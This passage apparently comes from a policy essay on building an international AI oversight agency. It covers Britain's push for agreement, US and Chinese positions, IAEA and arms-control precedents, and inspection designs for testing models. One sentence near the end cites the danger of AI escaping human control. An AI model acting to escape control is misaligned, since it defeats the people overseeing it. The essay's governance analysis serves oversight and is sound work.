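- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The outline has developers report and experts check, but it includes no penalty for a government that hides something and no deadline for incident reports. The same announcement describes a stricter British bill, which would give essential services, such as energy and water, 24 hours to report a serious cyberattack.

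Reporting to the public as well as to governments would help an international agency most, because a home state can't filter what a developer has already published. Much will depend on the standards that Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. These could require governments to pass on what they receive and specify who chooses the independent experts, who would be a much weaker check if the home state chose them.

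Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. A country with no testers of its own could then get an assessment from outside the developer's home state, but the September dispute showed that the US government can delay the institute's access to American models.

Britain plans to seek an international agreement on AI regulation before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order is understandable because one country's rules can't do much about developers elsewhere, but Britain will be asking other governments to accept duties that it has not yet put into its own law. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs the United States and China to take part.

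### What Washington and Beijing want

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan treats international bodies mainly as a place to compete with China. According to Scott and Pan, it aims to sell American AI abroad, strengthen export controls and counter Chinese influence in those bodies, but does not explain what the United States wants them to achieve. Michael Kratsios's warning in September about a drift toward global governance fits this approach. The export push is a further obstacle to certification, because an agency that could close foreign markets to American AI would threaten one of the plan's main aims.

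China is friendlier to international organisations. It hosts the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and, according to Scott and Pan, has co-written submissions to the UN's Global Digital Compact, a framework for cooperation on digital technology and AI. But this support does not necessarily mean China would agree to international inspection. The Shanghai body's announced aims do not include a duty to report, and Chinese law already restricts what companies may give to foreign authorities.

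American officials would object to an international AI agency because they oppose global governance as such, while Chinese officials would be more likely to accept one and then dispute what its staff could see.

### Would a leading power accept an agency that could bypass it?

Under any of these designs, the states with the most to hide can refuse to join. The IAEA is a weak precedent because the NPT requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers shared an interest in keeping those weapons from everyone else. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more in AI, and that countries with leading developers will probably refuse to share some information even when sharing it would serve the public.

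This objection is convincing against an agency with a right to go anywhere and see anything, but less so against one with narrower powers. The United States accepted international inspections of its private chemical plants, although it then weakened them.

One reply is that a government might open its own data centres in order to see inside its rival's. The Soviet Union long refused inspections on its territory, so its first arms control agreements with the United States, in the early 1970s, relied on satellites and other intelligence. Their later treaties included inspections. The bargain is harder to strike when one country is ahead, because that country has more secrets to lose.

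Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement that would reduce this risk. The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers used to test the other side's models. The inspected side would control the building and search people as they left, so that only the agreed results got out.

Other proposals would start small. Belfield suggests first checking whether companies have published the safety documents they promised, and only much later examining randomly chosen racks of chips. The IAEA also started small, with research reactors and small power reactors, and took about 13 years to agree on its model inspection rules. An AI agency may not have that long. Ansari warns that hardware checks depend on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips, which may not last. A modest start can also become permanent, as when European governments resisted changes to the checklist for their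 own export credit reports.

The remaining reply is that the danger is shared. At the hearing in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister read out a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Brundage notes that people generally don't want AI to escape control or to make biological weapons easier to build. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led even rivals to cooperate fairly quickly.

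A government that fears a common danger has good reason to want other countries' incident reports but much less reason to send its own, because it can benefit from the warnings whether or not it reports, unless the agency makes access depend on reporting. Governments may also be slow to see the danger, because some of the best evidence for it is in incident reports that other home governments have not passed on.
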